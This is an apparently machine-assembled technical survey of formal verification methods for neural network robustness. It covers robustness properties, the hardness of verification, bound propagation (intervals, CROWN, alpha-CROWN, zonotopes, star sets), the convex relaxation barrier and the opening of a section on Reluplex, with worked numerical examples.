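# Formal verification of neural network robustness: methods and the benchmark domains used to evaluate them

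## What does it mean to prove a network robust?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a stated set. A program called a verifier does the proving. Much of the interest in the subject goes back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that even very accurate image classifiers can change their answer when somebody alters the pixels imperceptibly (recounted in Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. High accuracy on test images does not rule out adversarial examples, because a test set is a finite list of points and adversarial examples can lie between them.

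### The verification query

Mathematically, a simple feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers V from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases B, and replaces every negative result with zero:

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The last layer usually skips the replacement step. Training sets the weights and biases, and after training the network is a fixed function f that turns one list of numbers into another. In a classifier, the output list holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

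A verification query is a statement about f. In the form that Cordeiro and colleagues give, it reads:

for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

P defines the set X of allowed inputs, and Q defines the acceptable outputs. Both usually consist of linear inequalities, and together they form a property, or specification. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, and a single one disproves the property.

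The most common property is local robustness. Take a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images 28 pixels high and 28 wide. The image is a list x of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let c be the digit that the network assigns to x, and let ε, the perturbation radius, be the largest change allowed to any one pixel. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x′ in [0, 1]^784: if |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every digit j other than c.

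The output condition consists of nine comparisons, one for each rival digit. The input condition describes a box with 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and all the pixels may change at once. (Measuring distance by the largest change to any single pixel is called using the L∞ norm.) Even when ε is tiny, the box holds too many images to check one at a time. If each pixel may shift by one grey level out of 255, it has at least two permitted values, so the box holds at least 2^784 distinct images, or about 10^236.

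Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness slightly differently, with a second constant δ that limits how far the output scores may move. This definition suits a network that outputs a quantity. For a classifier, the decision is what matters, and the scores can change considerably without changing it.

Proving local robustness does not prove that c is the correct class. A network that misclassifies an image of a 7 as a 1 can still be robust around that image. The proof also covers only images inside the box. People who want to verify a statement about digits in general have to settle for checking many small boxes around known images because, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use.

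Where the inputs are physical quantities, it is possible to ask for more. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, use a toy example in which a network steers an unmanned aircraft from two inputs, the distance x to an intruder and its angle of approach y. The property is:

for all x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]: f(x, y) < 20.

This query covers a whole region of situations rather than the surroundings of one reference input. It gives each input its own range, and its limit on the steering command comes from somebody's knowledge of what is safe. A real example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Under one of its properties, the network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing. Some properties cover every state a system can be in. *The 7th International Verification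 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes a set of control tasks, called cersyve, in which a safety condition must hold throughout a bounded state space of two to six dimensions. Region properties guarantee more than local robustness does, but somebody has to know the right answer across the region. An engineer can work that out for the geometry of two aircraft, but no one can specify exactly which combinations of pixel values make an image of a seven.

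### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or return an inconclusive result because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. Completeness does not guarantee speed, and complete verifiers regularly time out.

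Two entrants in the 2026 competition illustrate these terms. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for a counterexample and then computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs. If the bounds do not suffice, it returns "unknown", so it is incomplete by design. SobolBox evaluates the network at many sample points, then searches from the most promising ones for the extremes of the output. It reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it has reached contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and the tool's own description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

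Verification differs from testing and adversarial attack in the same way. An attack such as projected gradient descent starts at a point in the allowed box and repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most favours a wrong answer, while staying inside the box. If it succeeds, the property is disproved, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the input it found. If it fails, there may be no counterexample, or the search may have missed one, and the failure looks the same either way. More restarts make a missed counterexample less likely but cannot rule it out. This is a practical concern, and one competition benchmark, SoundnessBench, includes queries in which its designers planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes the corresponding point about simulation. Earlier certification work had put the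 collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that cannot show that a network with continuous inputs has no faults. Several verifiers still try an attack first, to disprove false properties quickly.

Randomized smoothing also yields "certified" robustness, but its certificate applies to a new classifier g rather than the network f, and holds with high probability (*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2020). For an input x, g returns the class that f most often returns when Gaussian noise is added to x. But the method scales. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) already certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of Euclidean length below 0.5.

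### Stable and unstable neurons

The ReLU makes a deterministic proof difficult because it makes f piecewise linear, and the number of pieces can be very large. Without the ReLU, f would be a single linear function, and its largest value over a box would be easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range raises the output.

Suppose a verifier has established that the input z to a neuron stays between l and u for every x in X. If l is at least zero, the ReLU always passes z through unchanged, and if u is at most zero, it always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace the ReLU with a linear function without losing precision. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and whether the ReLU passes z through or outputs zero depends on x.

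The toy steering network of Wang and colleagues, for example, has two hidden neurons and outputs ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y). For distances x in [4, 6] and angles y in [1, 5], the smallest value of 2x + 3y is 11 and the smallest value of x + y is 5. Both neurons are therefore stable, and the network equals the linear function x + 2y throughout the region. Its maximum is 6 + 10 = 16, which is below 20, so the property holds.

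If the angle's range is widened to [−3, 5], 2x + 3y can fall to 8 − 9 = −1, so its neuron becomes unstable and the proof needs two cases. Where 2x + 3y is positive, the output is x + 2y as before, which is at most 16. Where it is negative, the output is −(x + y), which is at most −1. The property still holds, but proving it takes twice the work.

Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k. Each case is easy to solve because once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, only linear inequalities remain, and linear programming solves those efficiently. The problem is hard because there can be so many cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

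That figure is an upper bound, and usually a very loose one, because many combinations never occur for any input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of n^((ℓ−1)d), up to a constant factor, on the number of linear pieces in a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n neurons. For six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, that is roughly 10^51, still too many to enumerate but far fewer than 10^90. In practice, it helps more that settling one neuron narrows the ranges of later neurons, which makes some of them stable. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, all the others were settled too.

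Stability also depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are. A neuron whose true input never goes below zero still counts as unstable if the verifier's estimated range for that input extends below zero. Stability depends on how the network is written, too. The tool Relusplitter, which supplied one of the 2026 competition benchmarks, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify.

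### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

For ReLU networks in general, almost certainly no method can avoid the case explosion altogether. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The proof shows that a verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

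A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or". Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work through this example:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x, which is linear. A clause with entries a, b and c becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 otherwise. The ReLU keeps the value at exactly 1 when two or three entries are true. The output layer adds up the clauses. For the inputs (0, 1, 1, 0) the sum is 3, so every clause holds. For (0, 1, 0, 0) it is 2, because the last clause fails. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some 0/1 input brings the output to 3, which makes the property "the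 output never reaches 3" false. A fast complete verifier would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

One gap remains, since a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.4. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to each input that was meant to reject these intermediate values. Sälzer and Lange showed that it fails, because with a tolerance t, the input 2t passes the check. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the argument, that a proposed solution is quick to check. A counterexample might in principle need numbers too long to write down, so they instead guessed whether each ReLU is on or off and used linear programming to check whether a counterexample exists for that guess. With these repairs the theorem holds, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

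A counterexample is short and can be checked by running the network, but no comparably short certificate is known to exist in general for showing that there are no counterexamples. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether a property holds for all inputs is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for "for all" questions, again with a single hidden layer and a single output.

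These worst-case results imply that no method handles every network quickly, unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, and nobody trains networks to encode logical formulas. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hardness can persist when small random noise is added to a network's parameters. The proof uses networks built from 3-SAT formulas, in which the gap between "satisfiable" and "far from satisfiable" grows with the number of clauses m. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, on every weight and bias then changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). So, given a standard assumption about what randomised algorithms can do, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every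 starting network.

Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict running times on networks trained on real data. Efficient methods remain possible where there are few unstable neurons, the number of inputs is fixed, the architecture is special, or training has left wide margins. Having few inputs gives only limited help, however. Froese and colleagues prove that enumerating the linear pieces is essentially the best general method, under a standard hypothesis about how long 3-SAT must take. The exponent in that method's running time grows with the number of inputs, so it may be tolerable for the two inputs of the steering example but is no use for a 784-pixel image.

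Having few unstable neurons is the more promising way to make verification tractable. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, and only unstable neurons need to count toward that bound because stable ones can be replaced by linear formulas. Early experiments partly support this. To prove one property for 41 of the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues' verifier made about 1.5 million case splits in total, although each network has up to 10^90 possible cases. It ran out of time trying to prove the same property for four other networks with the same architecture.

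## How can a verifier bound a network's outputs?

A verifier can bound a network's outputs by bound propagation, which starts from the permitted range of each input and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer. The verifier uses the range of a neuron's input to check whether the neuron is stable, and the range of the outputs can be enough to decide whether the property holds. The computed range may be wider than the true one but never narrower, so a proof that rests on it is sound. If the range is too wide, the verifier can't use it to prove the property, even when the property holds. The methods in this section differ in how much unnecessary width they add and how much computation they need to avoid it.

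### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic needs the least computation of any method, roughly as much as running the network twice. It applies the network's operations to ranges instead of single numbers. Adding [a, b] to [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d]. Multiplying [a, b] by a weight w gives [wa, wb] if w is positive and [wb, wa] if w is negative. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

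Wang and colleagues, who built the verifier ReluVal, use a toy steering network to show that the bounds from plain interval arithmetic can be too loose to prove a true property. With the distance x in [4, 6] and the angle y in [1, 5], interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] for the first hidden neuron, 2x + 3y, and [5, 11] for the second, x + y. Neither range contains a negative number, so the ReLUs change nothing. The output is the first neuron minus the second, so interval arithmetic puts it between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22. This range does not prove that the output stays below 20, although the true maximum is 16.

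To reach 22, the first neuron would have to output 27 while the second outputs 5. The first outputs 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second outputs 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1, so no input does both. Interval arithmetic cannot rule this combination out, because after the first layer it keeps only the two neurons' ranges and discards the fact that both depend on the same x and y. This is called the dependency problem, and it appears even in 2x − x. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2], while the true range is [0, 1].

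The error shrinks when the input ranges shrink. If the verifier halves the range of y, the output range is [2, 16] for y in [1, 3] and [6, 20] for y in [3, 5], which together make [2, 20]. Wang and colleagues count this as a proof because they accept an output of exactly 20. If the output must stay below 20, halving [3, 5] lowers the maximum to 19. Repeated splitting is a search method, which the next section covers, and it takes a great deal of computation when there are many inputs. Plain intervals remain useful in training, where the network can adapt to their looseness, but verifying an ordinary network usually takes tighter bounds.

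### Symbolic intervals

ReluVal reduces the dependency problem by carrying formulas as well as numbers through the network. For each neuron it stores a symbolic interval, a pair of linear formulas in the network's inputs that bound the neuron from below and above. In the first layer, both formulas equal the neuron's exact input. In later layers, the upper formula combines the previous layer's upper formulas where the weight is positive and its lower formulas where the weight is negative. The lower formula does the reverse. The verifier converts a formula to numbers only to check a sign or bound the output.

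In the steering example, both hidden neurons are stable, so their formulas pass through the ReLUs unchanged and the output formula is x + 2y. This formula gives the exact output range, [6, 16]. Symbolic intervals add no error when every neuron is stable.

Now suppose an unstable neuron has an input z that ranges from l = −2 to u = 4. ReluVal drops the formula and keeps only the constants 0 and 4 as lower and upper bounds. At z = 0 the true output is 0 and the upper bound is 4, so the error can be as large as u. Later layers also lose all information about how this neuron depends on the inputs.

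When the angle in the steering network has the wider range [−3, 5], the first neuron is unstable because its input runs from −1 to 27. The second neuron's input runs from 1 to 11. ReluVal replaces the first neuron's formula with the range [0, 27], which gives an output range of [−11, 26], while the true range is [−1.5, 16]. Plain interval arithmetic also gives [−11, 26], so one barely unstable neuron removes all the benefit of the formulas.

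Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals cut ReluVal's overestimation of the output range by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. They do not say which network or networks the figure comes from. Their experiments covered the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs each, and one MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons.

### Sloped lines instead of constants

Neurify, a successor to ReluVal, keeps a formula even at an unstable neuron. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, call its method symbolic linear relaxation. A linear relaxation encloses a nonlinear function between straight lines, and Neurify uses two parallel ones:

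u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

With l = −2 and u = 4, the slope is 2/3. The upper line rises from 0 at z = −2 to 4 at z = 4. It touches the ReLU at both ends, and its largest error is 4/3, at z = 0. The lower line touches the ReLU at z = 0 and errs by 4/3 at each end. In general, the largest error is −lu/(u − l), compared with u for ReluVal's constants. Wang and colleagues prove that no other line has a smaller maximum error. This holds for the upper line because any line that is on or above the ReLU at both ends of the range must also be on or above the line joining those two points throughout the range.

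The smaller error at each neuron is only part of the gain. Since z is itself a formula in the network's inputs, the relaxed bounds are formulas too, and later layers can still cancel terms against each other. In the steering network with the wider range, l = −1 and u = 27, so the slope is 27/28. The upper formula for the output is

27/28 · (2x + 3y + 1) − (x + y).

The upper formula's maximum, at x = 6 and y = 5, is exactly 16. This proves the property without the two-case split that the exact argument in the previous section needed. The lower formula's minimum is about −1.96, close to the true minimum of −1.5.

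Once a verifier has relaxed one neuron, later neurons have different upper and lower formulas, each with its own range. Neurify therefore relaxes each formula according to its range. For example, if a neuron's upper formula is positive over the whole region, Neurify passes it through the ReLU unchanged, even if the lower formula can be negative. Early errors do the most harm because they carry into every later layer, and Wang and colleagues show that they can grow exponentially before reaching the output.

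Wang and colleagues report that symbolic linear relaxation removes, on average, a further 59.64% of the overestimation that symbolic intervals leave, but they do not name the network behind this figure. They do give output widths for three fully connected MNIST networks, averaged over 100 images and five radii from 1 to 25 grey levels. The average width fell from 112 with plain intervals to 52 with symbolic linear relaxation on a network with 48 ReLUs, from 230 to 102 on one with 100, and from 1,271 to 624 on one with two hidden layers of 512.

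These reductions of 51% to 56% are much smaller than the roughly 94% that would result from cutting the error by 85.67% and then cutting the remainder by 59.64%. The measures differ, since the width of a range includes the true range as well as the error, but those two percentages probably still do not carry over to image networks with 784 inputs and large perturbations.

### Backward substitution

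Neurify builds its formulas forwards, from the inputs to the output, so it can miss terms that cancel. Take again the neuron with input z between −2 and 4, and call its output a. Suppose that two neurons in the next layer both compute a + 2 and that the network's output is their difference, which is always 0. Neurify finds an upper formula for the first neuron, ⅔(z + 2) + 2, and a lower formula for the second, ⅔z + 2. These differ by 4/3, so the computed output range is [−4/3, 4/3]. The range is too wide because Neurify uses the upper line for a in one formula and the lower line in the other, although a has only one value at a time.

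CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoids this by starting from the output. To find a lower bound on an output f, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write f as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. For each neuron in that layer, substitute its lower line if its coefficient in the sum is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs.
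3. Replace each of those inputs with its own weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

In the small example, the third step gives (a + 2) − (a + 2). The coefficient of a is zero, so no relaxation is needed and the bound is exactly 0. Backward substitution combines all the paths through a neuron before choosing a line for it.

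The procedure ends with a single linear function that lies below the network everywhere in the allowed set: f(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + c. If each input may move by at most ε from a reference value x⁰, the smallest value of that function is

a₁x⁰₁ + … + a_d x⁰_d + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

CROWN finds an upper bound by swapping the two lines in step 2. For a classifier, bounding the difference between two scores works better than bounding each score and subtracting. Zhang and colleagues bound the difference by subtracting one row of the last layer's weights from another before they start, so the terms the two scores share cancel.

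The lines depend on each neuron's l and u. A verifier computes these by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output, starting with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total work is proportional to m²n³. This is far more than plain intervals require, but almost all of it is matrix multiplication, and it requires no optimisation solver. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

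CROWN also handles activation functions that have no straight pieces, such as tanh and the sigmoid. If the curve bends in one direction throughout the range, the line joining its two ends bounds it on one side and a tangent bounds it on the other. If the range includes zero, the bend changes direction there, and CROWN uses two tangents, each passing through one end of the curve. Networks with these activations took about 20% longer to bound than ReLU networks.

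*An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019) introduced DeepPoly, a system that uses much the same method but comes from program analysis. It describes each neuron by an interval and linear constraints. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) place DeepPoly and CROWN in one framework. Unlike Neurify, both methods allow the lower and upper lines to have different slopes, and use this freedom to get tighter bounds.

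### Choosing the lower slope

For an unstable ReLU, the best upper line is always the one that joins the two ends. There are many candidates for the lower line, since any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. Neurify's choice of α = u/(u − l) minimises the largest error. CROWN instead minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, which is

½αl² + ½(1 − α)u².

For α between 0 and 1, the area between the ReLU and its lower bound αx over the input range [l, u] is linear in α. It is therefore smallest at α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and at α = 0 otherwise. For the range [−2, 4], the area is 2 with a slope of 1, 4 with Neurify's slope of 2/3, and 8 with a slope of 0. CROWN uses the slope of 1, although its largest error is then 2, compared with 4/3 for Neurify's slope.

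Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that also propagates linear bounds but gives both lines the same slope. For each method, they averaged the largest radius it could certify over the correctly classified images in a random sample of 100. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified an L∞ radius 21% larger than Fast-Lin did (0.00997 instead of 0.00823). On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the radius was 26% larger. CROWN took roughly twice as long per image on both networks, about 4 seconds on the first and 17 seconds on the second.

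No fixed rule is best for every neuron, because the best slope depends on what later layers do with the neuron's output. The steering network with the wider range makes this visible. Its lower bound is the minimum of α(2x + 3y) − (x + y) over the box, and it varies with α as follows:

| Slope α | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | −11 |
| 1/2 | −1.5 |
| 27/28 (Neurify) | −1.96 |
| 1 (CROWN) | −2 |

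The true minimum is −1.5, so a slope of one half gives an exact bound, and neither rule finds it.

α-CROWN, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, searches for the slopes. It treats the α of every unstable neuron as an adjustable number and improves them all by gradient ascent: it computes how the final bound would respond to a small change in each slope, then moves each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound. In the steering example, the bound equals −1 − α for slopes between 1/2 and 1. Starting from CROWN's slope of 1, the gradient therefore points downwards. Just below 1/2 the bound equals 3α − 3, and the gradient points back up. The search settles near 1/2.

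A real network may have thousands of slopes, and gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best combination. A worse combination only loosens the bound, because any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid one. The verifier can therefore stop the search at any time without losing soundness. The search uses operations that deep-learning software already runs quickly on graphics processors (GPUs).

The older way to obtain tight bounds was linear programming. A linear program does not have to choose one lower line. It can require an unstable neuron's output h to satisfy all three inequalities at once:

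h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Linear programs enclose each ReLU's graph in a triangle. If both methods use the same lower and upper bounds, l and u, on each ReLU's input, α-CROWN with the best possible slopes can match the linear program's output bounds but not improve on them, because the slopes correspond to variables in the program's dual, an equivalent form of the optimisation. Yet Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN often produced tighter output bounds, and did so one or two orders of magnitude faster.

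A linear program needs fixed values of l and u for every unstable neuron before it starts, because treating them as unknowns would make the problem nonlinear. Verifiers usually obtained these values with a fast method. In α-CROWN, the ranges of later neurons depend on the slopes of earlier ones, so gradient ascent improves those ranges along with the output bound. α-CROWN can therefore give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses the original ranges. When Xu and colleagues gave the improved ranges to a new linear program, its bound was again slightly tighter than α-CROWN's. Optimised slopes are still used in α,β-CROWN, which combines them with a search and took part in the 2026 competition, as Ladner and colleagues report.

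### Zonotopes and star sets

Another family of methods propagates the set of allowed inputs through the network. The verifier computes a set that contains every possible output of the first layer, uses that set as the input to the second layer, and repeats this through the last layer. The property holds if the final set contains no unacceptable output. The simplest sets are boxes, which the verifier propagates using interval arithmetic. Zonotopes and star sets also record how the neurons of a layer vary together.

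A zonotope consists of all points of the form

c + e₁g₁ + … + e_k g_k,

where c is a fixed centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each e is a number that varies independently between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope: the verifier multiplies the centre and the generators by the weight matrix and adds the biases to the centre. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the function in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new generator to represent the height of the band. With Neurify's slope, these are Neurify's two lines.

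In the steering example, x = 5 + e₁ and y = 1 + 4e₂, so the first neuron's input is 13 + 2e₁ + 12e₂. The relaxation adds a third term, 0.48e₃, for the error. The resulting output range is [−1.96, 16], the same as Neurify's. But a zonotope represents the error with its own variable, e₃. If two later neurons both receive a and the network subtracts one from the other, the e₃ terms cancel, and the verifier gets the exact answer without working backwards.

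Zonotopes are fast to compute and fairly precise, but the two lines that bound each unstable neuron must be parallel, so they cannot use CROWN's more flexible lower slopes. Each unstable neuron also adds one generator to the zonotope's description. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, showed that their zonotope verifier, DeepZ, could handle large networks. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ reached a verification accuracy of 97% at an L∞ radius of 0.1, in 133 seconds on average.

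A star set has the same form as a zonotope, except that the e's must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This lets it describe any bounded region with flat faces. For an unstable ReLU, a verifier can add a new variable with the three inequalities of the triangle. In the steering example, this gives [−1.5, 16], which is exact. The verifier can instead split the star into the part where z is at least zero and the part where z is at most zero, then apply the ReLU to each part exactly.

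Star sets are precise but require more computation than zonotopes. Computing the range of a zonotope takes one addition per generator, while computing the range of a star set requires solving linear programs. Exact treatment can also double the number of stars at every unstable neuron, which leads to the same case explosion described in the previous section.

Several current tools use these sets. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses several kinds of zonotope and can run them on a GPU. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, pushes many zonotopes through a network at once on a GPU. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, from Stony Brook University, use star sets. According to the tool descriptions in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, NNV first tries a relaxed star analysis, then a less conservative one that uses zonotopes as a filter. It computes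 exact stars only if those fail and exact analysis is possible. nnenum also uses several levels of abstraction, and like NNV it reserves the representation that takes the most computation for the problems that need it.

### The convex relaxation barrier

All the relaxations so far enclose each neuron separately, and the triangle is the tightest convex region that can enclose a single ReLU on a given input range. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The best bound any such relaxation can give therefore comes from using the triangle at every unstable neuron, with the tightest l and u that triangles can provide. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier and prove that solving the dual problem instead cannot give a tighter bound.

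To find out whether the limit matters in practice, they computed it by solving linear programs for every neuron in a network as well as for the outputs. Their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the result with a fast relaxation of the same family, an adversarial attack, and an exact solver limited to an hour per problem. The following figures are for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each is a bound on the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which a counterexample exists.

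| Training and radius | Attack: at least | Exact solver | Best separate relaxation: at most | Fast relaxation: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ε = 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples, ε = 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On adversarial examples, ε = 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To make relaxed bounds tight, ε = 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

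The third row shows most clearly that the barrier matters in practice. The exact solver proved that the robust error is at most 34.4%, while the best separate relaxation could prove only that it is at most 61.6%. At least 27% of the test images were provably robust, but no method in the family could verify them. Most of the looseness remained despite the large amount of extra computation. The last row is different because that network's training had already rewarded tight bounds.

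Salman and colleagues also estimated how large a perturbation each network could withstand, using ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius the relaxations could certify. Weak attacks may explain some of that gap, so it is a less direct measure of the barrier than the comparison with the exact solver.

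α-CROWN does not break the barrier, even though it can beat a linear program. The programs that it beats use loose ranges for the hidden neurons, whereas the barrier assumes the tightest ranges that separate relaxation can give.

The following example shows where the looseness comes from. Let x and y lie between −1 and 1, and let two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x − y). Each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper side of each triangle has a slope of one half:

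h₁ ≤ ½(x + y) + 1 and h₂ ≤ ½(x − y) + 1.

Adding these gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x + 2, which allows a sum of 3 at x = 1, although the true maximum is 2. Each triangle allows for error in the middle of its neuron's range, and the relaxation lets both errors take their largest values at once. The joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ x + 1, which holds throughout the box, prevents this and lowers the bound to exactly 2.

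Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities of this kind for groups of neurons. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) lists two such tools, kPoly and PRIMA, among the strongest incomplete verifiers of its time. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since there are very many possible groups and finding good inequalities for each takes work. In that paper's comparison, PRIMA ran on a GPU and 20 processors, while β-CROWN, which splits unstable neurons instead, ran on a GPU and one processor.

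A verifier can also pass the barrier while relaxing each neuron separately. The triangle bounds a neuron's output using only the weighted sum z, not the individual values that form it. For example, if h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper side is h ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂). This allows h = ½ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the true output is 0. The inequality h ≤ x₂ is also valid and removes this error. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops tighter single-neuron relaxations of this type. Its fast propagation algorithm uses no constraints that link neurons, yet it outperformed the best method that the barrier allows.

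Semidefinite programming, a more general and more computationally demanding form of convex optimisation, can also capture interactions within a layer. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can still give a tighter bound when a layer has only one neuron. Current verifiers tend to add constraints selectively. For example, α,β-CROWN includes cutting planes in its GPU-based bound propagation. These are additional linear inequalities that remove part of the relaxed region without removing any point that the network can reach.

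## How does a verifier reach a definite answer?

When the bounds are too loose to decide a property, a complete verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. A smaller case has narrower ranges and fewer unstable neurons, so its bounds are tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

A network with a single input is enough to show this:

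f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1].

The property is that f(x) stays below 0.6. It holds, because f is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then stays level. But both neurons are unstable, and a linear relaxation fails. The upper line for the first neuron is ½(x + 1), and the best lower line for the second is ½(x − 0.5), so the upper bound on f is

½(x + 1) − ½(x − 0.5) = 0.75.

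The verifier then splits on the sign of x. If x is at most 0, both neurons output zero and f is 0. If x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs x, and x − 0.5 is a lower bound on the second neuron's output, so f is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the property. The second neuron is still unstable when x is positive, but the verifier doesn't have to split it. When many neurons can stay unsplit, the search finishes in far fewer than 2^k cases.

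### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, a verifier built by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex gives every variable a value, then repairs violations one at a time by moving an out-of-range variable back into its permitted range and adjusting the variables that depend on it. Reluplex adds a pair of variables for each ReLU, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(0, input). It repairs out-of-range variables first, then looks for a pair that violates the ReLU equation and changes one of the two variables to satisfy it.

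Reluplex can sometimes find a solution by repairing variable values alone, without splitting any ReLU into cases. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a tiny network copies its input when the input is between 0 and 1, and the question is whether it can output at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero, raises the output to 0.5, and works back through the equations until the input is also 0.5. These values satisfy every constraint, so they are a solution.

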